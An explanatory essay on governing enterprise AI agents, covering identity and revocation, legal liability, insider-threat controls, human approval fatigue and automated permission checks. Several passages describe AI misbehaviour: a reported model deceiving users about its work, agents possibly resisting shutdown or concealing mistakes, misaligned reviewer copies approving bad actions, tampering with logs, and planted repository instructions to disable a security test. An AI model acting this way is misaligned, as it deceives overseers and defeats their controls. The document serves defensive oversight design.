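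A complete chain can also be misleading. In another of the Five Eyes agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, and uses it to modify contracts and approve payments. The agent performs these actions under its own trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and the company is slow to detect the fraud. If the agent hands part of the work to other agents, investigators also need a record of each handover. The agencies would let agents delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

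### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

Dismissing an employee normally removes the person from the building and disables their login. With agents, OpenAI treats stopping one and revoking its authority as separate operations, because neither accomplishes the other.

Suppose the customer-case agent starts sending the wrong records to customers and the security team terminates its process. The agent may already have given the mail service a token and forty messages to send that evening. If so, the token is still valid and the mail service will send them. Now suppose the team revokes the agent's credentials but leaves the process running. The agent can't get anything new from the database, but it still has the records it has already read, and it can keep working with files on its own machine or with any credential the team has overlooked.

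Revocation is also often not immediate. Many services accept a signed token after checking its signature and expiry time, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. A revoked token therefore keeps working at those services until it expires or someone notifies them. Conditional Access, one of Microsoft's main controls, is a set of policies that applies when an agent requests a token, so a new blocking policy takes effect at the next request. Techzine reports that Okta's Universal Logout can deactivate all of an agent's access tokens when the agent departs from its intended purpose. Short-lived credentials help in either case because they limit how long a token missed by revocation remains usable.

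How many agents are shut off at once also matters, as does how much authority is revoked. Microsoft lets administrators disable a single agent, every agent made from one blueprint, or all agents in the organisation. It warns that disabling all agents can break existing agents and some Microsoft products, and can push teams towards older kinds of identity that are harder to see. OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest authority involved, then verifying that downstream work has stopped. It also advises companies to rehearse these steps before they give agents broad autonomy.

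### Co-worker, workload or extension of the user

Vendors disagree about what kind of identity an agent should have, and OpenAI has taken more than one position. When it launched Frontier in February 2026, OpenAI said it had started from how companies manage growing numbers of people. It said AI co-workers would learn from experience "just like people do" and become "dependable teammates". The Decoder reported that a single identity and access management system would cover both human employees and AI agents.

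OpenAI's August security guide warns against giving agents the same kind of identity as staff, and there are practical reasons for this. An employee proves who they are with a password or a fingerprint and then keeps much the same access for months. An agent is a program, so it can prove its identity through the machine it runs on and get new credentials for every task. An agent with a staff account tends to get staff-style access too, including the long-lived credentials that the guide advises against.

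Microsoft has tried to satisfy both sides by making some agents look like employees to their colleagues while its login system treats them as programs. Agents that need to work as members of a team can have what Microsoft calls an agent's user account. The documentation gives the example of long-term "digital employees" with mailboxes, chat access and inclusion in HR systems, and Microsoft also puts such agents in the organisation chart. The account is much more restricted than a colleague's. It cannot have a password or hold a privileged administrator role, and its permissions typically resemble those of a guest. The design is sensible engineering, but a colleague deciding whether to trust an agent's message will mostly go by its mailbox and its place in the organisation chart.

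OpenAI's more recent products are less like co-workers. In September OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents that *Introducing dots* describes as "an extension of you". *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December, calls them proactive personal assistants that can take on "ongoing responsibilities". It also announces that they are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, so a company that wants to register each agent before it starts work may have to act quickly.

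A different objection to the new wording comes from Okta's advice that companies treat agents as identities in their own right "rather than as extensions of the human users who deploy them". When an agent works under a person's login, it is hard to tell afterwards which of the two did what. OpenAI's phrase is about how the product should feel to its user, and it doesn't settle whose name appears in a log. Still, OpenAI's security team seems to have a better position on identity than its marketing team does.

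### How far the comparison with staff holds

Identity systems are only a small part of why companies trust their staff. Employees usually know when to ask for guidance, and they want to keep their jobs and have a good reputation with future employers. Each also does one job, slowly enough for colleagues to notice problems.

Agents have some of this judgement but exercise it less consistently. A manager who has seen a clerk refer one contract renewal to a superior can expect the clerk to refer the next one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical, because of randomness in the model or differences in the other material it has read. They conclude that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. OpenAI, by contrast, promotes its workspace agents partly on their ability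 to "ask for approval when needed".

Dismissal has no real counterpart for AI agents. Developers reward and penalise models during training, which shapes how agents later behave, but training ends before the customer's company is involved. Switching off an agent doesn't deter the copy that starts the next day. If an agent did act to avoid a shutdown, as the agencies think possible, the threat of one might even encourage it to conceal mistakes.

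An agent has no career to protect, but its developer can lose customers over a bad reputation and so has a reason to build better agents. A deployer can also use the agent's record as evidence about its future conduct, even if the record gives the agent no incentive to behave well. The strength of that evidence can partly be calculated.

Suppose each task carries the same unknown probability *p* of a serious failure, independently of the others. The chance of *n* tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after 300 clean tasks, a deployer can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a 1% rate, a clerk who handles 20 cases a day would have one serious failure a week, while an agent that handles 2,000 would have 20 a day. The agent builds up its record faster than the clerk, which helps. But the calculation assumes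 that future tasks resemble past ones, and promoting the agent means giving it different tasks.

The comparison between agents and employees fails most plainly on numbers and speed. A company can create many agents from one blueprint, and Microsoft allows them to inherit permissions from it automatically. Under one setting, any permission an administrator later adds to the blueprint for a given application passes to all its agents. Copies of the same model are also likely to share blind spots, so a second agent may repeat a mistake that a second clerk would have caught. The Five Eyes agencies add that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

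Unlike a human clerk, an agent can keep its name, sponsor, permissions and place on the organisation chart while its supplier replaces the model that makes its decisions. After such an update, the agent's existing record reflects the work of the previous model.

A newer model may well be better than its predecessor, but it can also be less honest. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the technology newsletter Platformer. Executives reassured users that dots would run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which the company considered much better aligned. OpenAI caught the problem before release, but a customer who assumed that each version would behave as well as the last would have been wrong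 about honest reporting, which a supervisor depends on to keep the record at all.

A cautious deployer would treat a new model as a new employee. It would repeat its tests and reduce the agent's autonomy until the new model had a record of its own. The Five Eyes agencies recommend keeping earlier versions so that an organisation can return to one it knows behaves well. Companies that use a model on the supplier's servers can do this only while the supplier keeps the old one running. The checklist in OpenAI's guide calls for a fresh review when an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment, but not when its model changes. This looks like an oversight, given how much else the guide covers.

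Agents can also change in smaller ways without an update. Agents on Frontier build up memories of past work, which OpenAI says improves their performance. People change with experience too, but a manager has had a lifetime's practice in judging how a person is likely to change, and very little practice in judging this for agents.

### Who answers for an agent

The law has well-developed rules for the mistakes of employees and for the defects of products, and an AI agent fits neither set neatly.

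Under vicarious liability, an employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. This requires an employee to have done something wrong, such as giving careless advice. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot itself be negligent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The word "agent" is unhelpful here because in law it means a person or company with authority to act for someone else.

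Under product liability law, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer, often without proving carelessness, but has to show that the product was defective. This is straightforward when a brake fails, but much harder when a model that answers nearly all questions correctly gets one wrong, because nobody has settled what error rate makes such a model defective.

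The best-known case about a company's AI system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

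Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to suspect that one part of the site was less reliable than another.

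*Moffatt* is narrower than people often suggest when they cite it as proof that companies are liable for whatever their AI systems do. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot gave information but took no action. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which depended on the airline's own lack of care. If a human clerk had given the careless advice, the airline would have been liable however well it had trained the clerk, but a company that could show it had tested its chatbot properly might have an argument against liability under *Moffatt*.

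Other rules close much of that gap. In Britain, the consumer regulator's guidance already makes a business as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, or that they could not have foreseen it. Air Canada's argument, at least as the tribunal understood it, would now fail at the outset in California.

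Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, two parties' automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed the systems' actions. A company whose agent renews a document-signing subscription should therefore expect to be bound by the renewal. The company might argue that the agent exceeded its authority, but the vendor saw only a valid order and a successful payment.

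Developers are more exposed to liability than they were. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants do not have to prove fault. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove, a court may presume one if the claimant shows that it is likely. Developers also remain responsible for defects that arise from updates under their control, which is relevant when an update makes a model worse. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data in business use. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as Moffatt's or those of a firm whose agent pays the wrong supplier.

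American courts have moved in a similar direction, mostly in early rulings that let claims proceed. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which makes recruitment software. The applicant alleged that employers had delegated rejecting candidates to the software, and the judge accepted that this could make Workday the employers' agent in the legal sense. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed claims that a chatbot app was a defective product. Neither ruling decided whether the company was liable. California's suit against OpenAI over a break-in by its agents may test how far a developer is legally responsible for agents it was running itself.

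For now, a customer who has lost money through a company's agent should usually claim against the company, since the customer dealt with the company and the agent has no money to pay. The company may then try to recover the money from its supplier. Its chances depend largely on their contract, and software contracts commonly cap what the supplier has to pay. The sponsor named in the company's directory is accountable to the company, but that title doesn't by itself make the sponsor liable to the customer.

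## Agents as adversaries: planning for an agent that works against its deployer

Under the adversary model, the deployer assumes that an agent may misuse the access its work requires, and arranges the work in advance so that the agent can do only limited damage and will have trouble hiding it. A deployer can plan this way without believing that its agents are hostile, just as a bank can require two officials to sign a large cheque without suspecting either of them. Contracts and liability rules, by contrast, settle who pays after an agent has done harm.

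Security teams already plan this way for insider threats from their own colleagues. Google DeepMind calls untrusted agents "potential insider threats" in its roadmap for controlling its agents, according to Rowe (2026) in *New Google Framework Dubs AI Agents as 'Potential Insider Threats'*. The American cybersecurity agency CISA revised its insider threat guide in September for the first time since 2020, and SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) highlights the guide's attention to AI.

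### Hijacked agents and misaligned agents

The word "insider" can cover more than disloyalty. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), in *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, define an insider threat as the potential for someone with authorised access to harm an organisation, "either maliciously or unintentionally". This includes an employee who falls for a fraudulent email. Their institute, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has studied insiders since 2001 and holds records of more than 3,000 incidents. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) points out that American government definitions are equally broad, and argues that AI models will pose the same insider risks as human staff. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, defines an insider more narrowly as someone who betrays trust,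 which hardly describes the employee deceived by an email.

With agents, the broad definition groups together two adversaries that need different handling. A hijacked agent follows an outsider's instructions, while a misaligned agent pursues its own aims. The nearest human equivalents are an employee who has been conned and one who is disloyal. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use "insider threat" for a compromised agent and discuss deceptive agents separately.

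Many controls work against both misaligned agents and agents misled by planted instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private code repository that contains planted instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The repository's rules block the unsafe changes, and the agent may propose a fix but not merge it into the main code. The same rules would stop a misaligned agent that tried to disable the test without being instructed to. The tool model's other limits and quick revocation also work against both kinds of agent.

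Other controls help only against hijacking. The Frontier Model Forum describes what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. One proposed rule is never to give an agent all three. Removing untrusted content closes the main route an outsider could use to steer the agent. But a misaligned agent could leak private data without any untrusted content, as long as it had a way to send the data out. CaMeL's labels have a similar limit, since they would show nothing unusual if the trusted model that writes the program were itself misaligned.

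A deployer worried about misalignment therefore also needs to monitor tasks in which the agent reads only trusted material. After a hijacking, the deployer can remove the planted text, clear the agent's memory and start a new copy, which should work normally until somebody plants more text. But a new copy of a misaligned agent would have the same aims as the old one, so the deployer could not trust it to replace the old one or investigate it. Good test results are also less reliable, because agents may behave differently under evaluation, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn.

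### Insider-threat practice, from hiring to investigation

The programme that Gardner and colleagues recommend starts with a background check before hiring. The check covers criminal convictions, credit history, qualifications and past jobs, and includes conversations with former employers. Riskier positions require more thorough checks, and moving an employee into one may justify a new investigation.

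Security Magazine proposes that companies run "background checks" on agents, vetting them as closely as high-risk human hires. A company can also put an agent through thousands of trial tasks in an afternoon, including some designed to provoke misconduct, which no job applicant would agree to. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend simulated attacks before deployment, along with attempts to draw out abilities that ordinary tests miss.

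Most people behave well in an interview, so a background check is useful mainly because it shows how they behaved when nobody was assessing them for the job. The closest equivalent for an agent is its record with other customers, but the company selling the agent holds much of that record. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies personnel security to AI, raises a similar worry about research on AI safety and security, much of which technology companies fund or conduct. The paper compares this to the time when tobacco companies sponsored most research on smoking. The comparison is harsh, since AI developers do publish unflattering results about their own models. Still, the seller has a financial interest in the sale, and few employers would accept a reference from someone who earned a commission on the hire.

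Screening also does little about hijacking, because planted text can mislead even an agent with good aims, just as an honest employee can be misled. Tests can measure how easily this happens.

Least privilege is easier to apply to agents than screening is. Gardner and colleagues observe that when people change jobs within an organisation, it tends to give them the access they now need without removing the access they had before. Companies tolerate this partly because reviewing permissions is tedious and removing them causes complaints. A company can give an agent new permissions for each task without causing complaints, so it has less excuse for letting them accumulate.

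Separation of duties means dividing a process among several people so that nobody can commit fraud or sabotage alone. For example, one person writes a piece of software, another reviews it and a third tests it. Gardner and colleagues add that people are less likely to do wrong if they first have to find an accomplice. Anyone who asks a colleague to join in risks being reported. Still, in one of their cases, a clerk at a motor vehicle department and three accomplices issued more than 1,000 fraudulent driving licences over five years.

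The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners propose dividing work among agents in the same way, with separate roles for planning a task, reading data and taking action. This is practical because an extra agent costs little, whereas Gardner and colleagues warn that small organisations may not have enough staff to separate duties. They also find that workers easily get round a separation that exists only as a written policy, so the repository itself should block the coding agent from merging its own changes. Separating duties forces a dishonest worker to find an accomplice, but a misaligned agent may not need to look for one. If the reviewer is another copy of that agent, it may already have the same aims.

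Once people are at work, the programme compares their behaviour with what is normal for them and for colleagues in similar jobs. Gardner and colleagues describe a research chemist who downloaded 15 times as much data as the next highest user in the months before he joined a competitor. His employer noticed only after he resigned. A senior analyst at a financial firm came in every Sunday for two years to copy the records of 20,000 mortgage applicants at a time. The firm noticed that he came in on Sundays but thought he was working hard.

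Some of these signals don't apply to agents. According to a sponsored post from the company QA, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, security programmes expect people to keep fairly predictable hours and to explain themselves when asked. An agent can run at any hour, so working every Sunday is not suspicious in itself. Its volume of work may not mean much either if it handles ten cases one day and a thousand the next. Its actions within each case are more revealing. The customer-case agent normally opens one customer's record for each complaint, so it deserves attention if it opens forty for a single complaint.

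A baseline is better at revealing a hijacked agent than a misaligned one. A hijacked agent worked normally until it read the planted text, so there is a change to detect. Human insiders often change too, and Gardner and colleagues list warning signs such as sudden debt, unexplained wealth and resentment over a missed bonus or a demotion. An agent that was misaligned from the start would have no earlier good behaviour to compare with, so its misconduct would be part of the baseline. The guide notes the same problem with people whose wrongdoing nobody has noticed.

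Gardner and colleagues want the organisation to investigate every report of suspicious behaviour until it has settled on a response. In some of their cases, supervisors had let small breaches pass, and the culprits went on to larger ones. An investigator can test an agent in a way that would be impossible with a person, by giving a copy the same task hundreds of times and changing one document at a time to see when the behaviour returns. If it stops when one supplier's email is missing, hijacking is the likely explanation. If it continues whatever the agent reads, the company should look at the task, the agent's standing instructions and the model. The method is weaker if the agent can tell that it is being tested.

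Responding quickly enough is a bigger difficulty. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 heads of security in which detection and response took an average of 15 hours. Trellix, which commissioned the survey, sells security products and has an interest in alarming figures. But if the average is roughly right, an agent that handles 2,000 cases a day would handle another 1,250 before anyone stopped it.

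### Reports, records and permissions

Human insiders have given employers good reasons to follow three rules, which matter more with agents than with staff. Deployers should not treat an agent's own account of its work as evidence, they should keep its records where it has no write access, and they must not let it change its own permissions.

The guide by Gardner and colleagues describes a software engineer at a government agency who learned that her employer planned to demote her. Before resigning, she deleted the agency's only copy of the source code for an important program, and said she had been wiping her laptop before returning it. Investigators later found an encrypted copy at her home, and it took nine months to get the key from her. Her explanation was plausible, and the agency had no independent record to check it against.

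When the coding agent reports that all the tests have passed, the company should get the result from the system that ran them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend flagging differences between what an agent says it will do and what it does, and using several independent monitoring systems to check its reports against system logs. An agent's admission that it disabled a test is still a good reason to investigate, but the company shouldn't skip its checks because the agent denies disabling one.

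The check works only if the agent could not have altered the logs. In another of the guide's cases, an executive director wrote cheques to himself, recorded regular suppliers as the payees, and changed the bank statements to match his forged invoices. Anyone who audited the files would have found them in order, but a statement sent directly from the bank to someone else would have exposed him.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents in isolated environments without write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. OpenAI includes tampering with controls and audit records among the failures that companies should test for. The most useful record usually comes from the system where the action took effect. For example, a payment service's list of transfers is better evidence than a log kept on the machine where the agent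 runs its commands.

The case for not letting an agent control permissions is much the same. A network administrator described by Gardner and colleagues was the only person with the passwords to a government body's network, and refused to authorise any other administrators. After he fell out with his employer, it was locked out of its main network for nearly two weeks and lost between $200,000 and $900,000. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. This is simple for the customer-case agent, which doesn't need to change any permissions. It is harder for an agent that helps the IT department manage accounts, because changing permissions is its job. The company can at least prevent that agent from changing its own account or those of other agents.

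These rules also protect against hijacked agents, since an outsider may want to erase the traces of an attack. If hijacking were the only concern, a company might relax the rules for an agent that never reads anything from outside. That would be a mistake if the agent were misaligned.

### A hundred copies of one employee

Companies that guard against human insiders assume that most of their staff are honest. If each of 100 clerks independently has a 1% chance of being dishonest, the company should expect about one dishonest clerk. The chance of at least one is 63%, but the chance of ten or more is negligible. The other clerks can notice any theft, report it and keep the office running while the company investigates.

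Now suppose the company replaces the clerks with 100 copies of one AI model, and there is a 1% chance that the model is seriously misaligned. The expected number of misaligned agents is still one, but there is a 99% chance that the company has none and a 1% chance that it has 100. In the bad case, the company can't detect the problem by comparing agents with their peers, because they all behave alike, and it would have to suspend the whole department to stop the misaligned agents.

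Copies of the same model can behave differently because they have different instructions, memories and tasks, so misconduct that appears in one setting may never appear in another. Their similarity also has advantages, because what the company learns about one copy probably applies to the others, and one repair may fix them all. Text planted to hijack agents affects only those that read it, but if it misleads one copy, it is likely to mislead the next one that reads it.

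The likeness between copies matters most when one agent checks another. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of bad actions. If their mistakes are independent, the second reviewer misses a tenth of what the first one missed, so both miss

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

Suppose instead that the second reviewer repeats the first one's verdict half the time and judges independently the rest of the time. Then both miss

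0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5.5%.

If the second reviewer always repeats the first reviewer's verdict, the pair misses 10% of bad actions, the same as one reviewer alone. More generally, if *c* is the share of cases in which the second reviewer repeats the verdict, the pair misses 1% + 9% × *c* of bad actions.

Adding reviewers of the same kind hardly helps beyond the first few. If each reviewer misses 10% of bad actions, and all of them share one verdict in half of the cases and judge independently in the rest, three reviewers together miss 5.05% of bad actions. Ten miss just over 5%, because extra reviewers don't reduce the misses in cases where all of them share a verdict.

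The figure of one half is assumed for this example, and the company would have to measure the true figure for any pair of models. Testing each reviewer separately won't reveal it, because each misses 10% of bad actions in all three versions of the calculation. The company has to give both reviewers the same set of known bad actions and count how many get past both. Out of 1,000, about 10 would get past both if the reviewers were independent, and about 55 would if the second repeated the first reviewer's verdict half the time.

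The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Approval by several agents is much less useful if they all run on the same model. Models from different developers should share fewer mistakes, though they may still share some because they learn from similar text. A person's mistakes probably overlap less with a model's, but people are slow and have their own failings as reviewers. The calculation also covers only honest mistakes. A misaligned reviewer that recognised a bad action might approve it anyway, and its test score would not predict that.

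### The case against assuming hostility

These precautions can make agents less useful. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that restricting an agent's scope may limit what people can do with it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. A company that also followed their advice to keep agents away from sensitive work would give up many of the jobs it wanted agents for.

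Some precautions, however, are much more burdensome than others. A coding agent doesn't need to edit its own logs or extend its own permissions to fix a bug, so forbidding both barely limits its work. Having a person read every change it makes takes a lot of time, and false alarms add to it. It makes sense to apply the light precautions everywhere and save the burdensome ones for actions that would do serious harm. Gardner and colleagues reason in the same way about people. No organisation has the resources to prevent every incident, so it has to decide which assets it most needs to protect.

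OpenAI warns that strict controls can also drive staff to less governed tools. It offers no measurements, but the same thing happens when people email work documents to their personal accounts because the official system is too slow.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose strict controls prevent 90% of the expected harm from agents, but a share *x* of the work moves to tools with no controls. The remaining harm, as a share of the original, is

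0.1 × (1 − *x*) + *x* = 0.1 + 0.9*x*.

Milder controls that prevent 80% of the harm and drive nobody away leave 0.2 of it, so the strict controls are worse once more than about 11% of the work has moved. This assumes that the work that moves is as risky as the work that stays. It could easily be riskier if people are most tempted to go elsewhere when a control has blocked them.

This is an argument for controls that people will tolerate, and it doesn't settle whether agents are trustworthy. OpenAI suggests that when a control blocks a task, the operators should be able to see which limit blocked it and what evidence would justify an exception. A company can also restrict which outside tools its staff can reach, though this further reduces goodwill. Monitoring raises a separate privacy problem, because a system that records everything an agent does also records a lot about the person using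 it. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring that respects users' privacy as an open problem.

The most fundamental objection is that the danger comes from the access an agent is given and has little to do with the agent. *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* (Cosgrove, 2026) and Centric Consulting's *AI Agents Aren't Creating Security Problems, They're Revealing Them* both take this view. Companies copy permissions from one employee to the next, let people keep old access when they change roles, and leave temporary file shares open for years. Sensitive material stayed private mainly because it was hard to find, and an agent can find it easily. On this account, a company that fixed its permissions would solve most of the problem and have little need to plan for a hostile agent.

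The usual reply is that agents use permissions that people would leave alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Security Teams Can Manage Agentic AI Risks* argues that an agent will exploit every permission it has in pursuit of its goals, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, expects an agent to make full use of an identity that grants too much access. Both overstate the point, because an agent asked to summarise one complaint doesn't normally open every record it could reach. Still, surplus access is more dangerous with an agent that occasionally uses it than with a clerk who never did.

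Both sides would rightly start by removing the surplus access, because that would also help against human insiders. They disagree about the access that remains, since some access is dangerous even when the job requires it. The executive director who wrote cheques to himself needed access to the bank accounts to run the organisation. A review of his permissions would probably have left that access in place, but a second person checking the payees could have caught him.

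## Human approval and automated monitoring: how well supervision works

Organisations can supervise AI agents before, during or after their work. With approval before an action, the harness pauses until somebody allows the step. With live monitoring, the agent keeps working while a person or program watches and can interrupt it. With review afterwards, somebody examines the finished work and the record of how the agent did it. Similarly, a second person could check the director's payees before each cheque goes out, watch payments as they clear and stop a suspicious one, or go through the bank statements at the end of the month.

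The tool model needs supervision least, because enforced limits are supposed to provide most of the protection. It uses approval mainly when a task would take the agent past those limits, as when Progent proposes to expand an agent's permissions. The employee model relies on approval for larger decisions and on review of finished work, and under graduated autonomy, review slowly replaces approval. The adversary model depends most on live monitoring, because a hostile agent could do harm between reviews.

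In practice people mix the three. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use coding agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. But 40.2% also reported letting agents run with little active monitoring. One interviewee described his method as "just hope it does the right thing".

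### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because if 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive person would approve 97 of them. A better test is whether people reject the dangerous requests.

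Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked only six that the check allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

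Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, with nothing to lose. People protecting their own files would probably do better. But the low stakes don't explain the decline during a session, since they were the same throughout.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had no company backing and studied 113 Americans who do not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. When the assistant asked permission for every action, participants approved 40% of those seven. In a second group, a model had already let eight actions through, so participants saw only ten prompts. They approved 46%.

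Nearly halving the number of prompts therefore didn't make people stricter. Fatigue is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the study took only about 11 minutes. Some approvals were also reasonable. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they may well have welcomed. About a third of the first group let it read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet, which is harder to defend, although no real messages or files were at risk.

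Yan asked a third group to set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. For 114 of the 140 rules, they chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, so this seemingly cautious choice usually still led to approval. The comparison with the other groups is imperfect, because these people saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them.

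Human approval works poorly partly because users get poor information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, reports that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents' handling of files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files.

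Even a full description of an action may not be enough to judge it, because the information needed may lie outside the action, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. The customer-case agent's request to correct a contact address looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent is about to send private details there. A plan for the whole task gives people more to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests, though many of the rejected plans were probably just poor ways to do the work.

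Asking for approval more often can also make supervision worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget, and each prompt uses some of it. Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the effect. Suppose one system sends a reviewer only half of the harmful actions, but prompts so rarely that the reviewer keeps refusing at the early rate of 17%. It stops 0.5 × 17% = 8.5% of harmful actions. If another system sends every action and the reviewer's refusal rate falls to the later 5%, it stops 5% of harmful actions.

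In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Because these are self-reports, actual review is probably less careful. The researchers warn against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what users want, since people may approve because they are tired or facing a deadline. For the same reason, a long run of approved actions is weak evidence that an agent should be given more autonomy.

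### Supervision by experienced users

People who tire of approval prompts may still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions up to early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

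Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the reasons people gave for interrupting have little to do with safety. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). The figures also don't show how many uninterrupted turns anyone was watching.

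Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest. Under the employee model, an agent should show this kind of judgement, although Anthropic accepts that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, the share of tool calls with some human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. These figures are a model's estimates, and Anthropic regards them as upper limits.

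Review afterwards is also limited by how much people can check. At Meta, the number of code changes per developer rose by 51% while reviewers' capacity stayed flat, and the share of changes that received a timely review fell, according to *RADAR at Meta* (2026), a commentary on the company's automated code review. Meta's automated reviewer examined more than 535,000 changes and accepted over 331,000. The accepted changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes reviewed by people, but the system sorts changes by risk, so it presumably left the hardest ones to people. At OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues also turned to automated review because agents were producing more code than people could check thoroughly (*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, 2025).

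Late review works fairly well for code, which a company can correct before release. It works badly for an email to the wrong customer.

### How often automated checks are wrong

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most approval prompts, the default in Claude Code. Read-only actions, such as reading a file, skip the check. For riskier actions, a second AI model reads the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, because those could persuade it to approve a bad action. A fast first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage reasons about them. If the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person.

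Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar system called Auto-review. The agent works inside a sandbox, and when it needs to act outside the sandbox, a separate reviewer agent approves or refuses the request.

Such a check can miss a harmful action or raise a false alarm over a harmless one. Anthropic published the rates of both errors for the first version of auto mode. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, then tested it independently on tasks that deliberately left their scope or risk unclear. The August figure comes from a test with Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

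| Who measured | What they counted | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10,000 real actions by agents its employees were using | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% | Not measured |
| Anthropic | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
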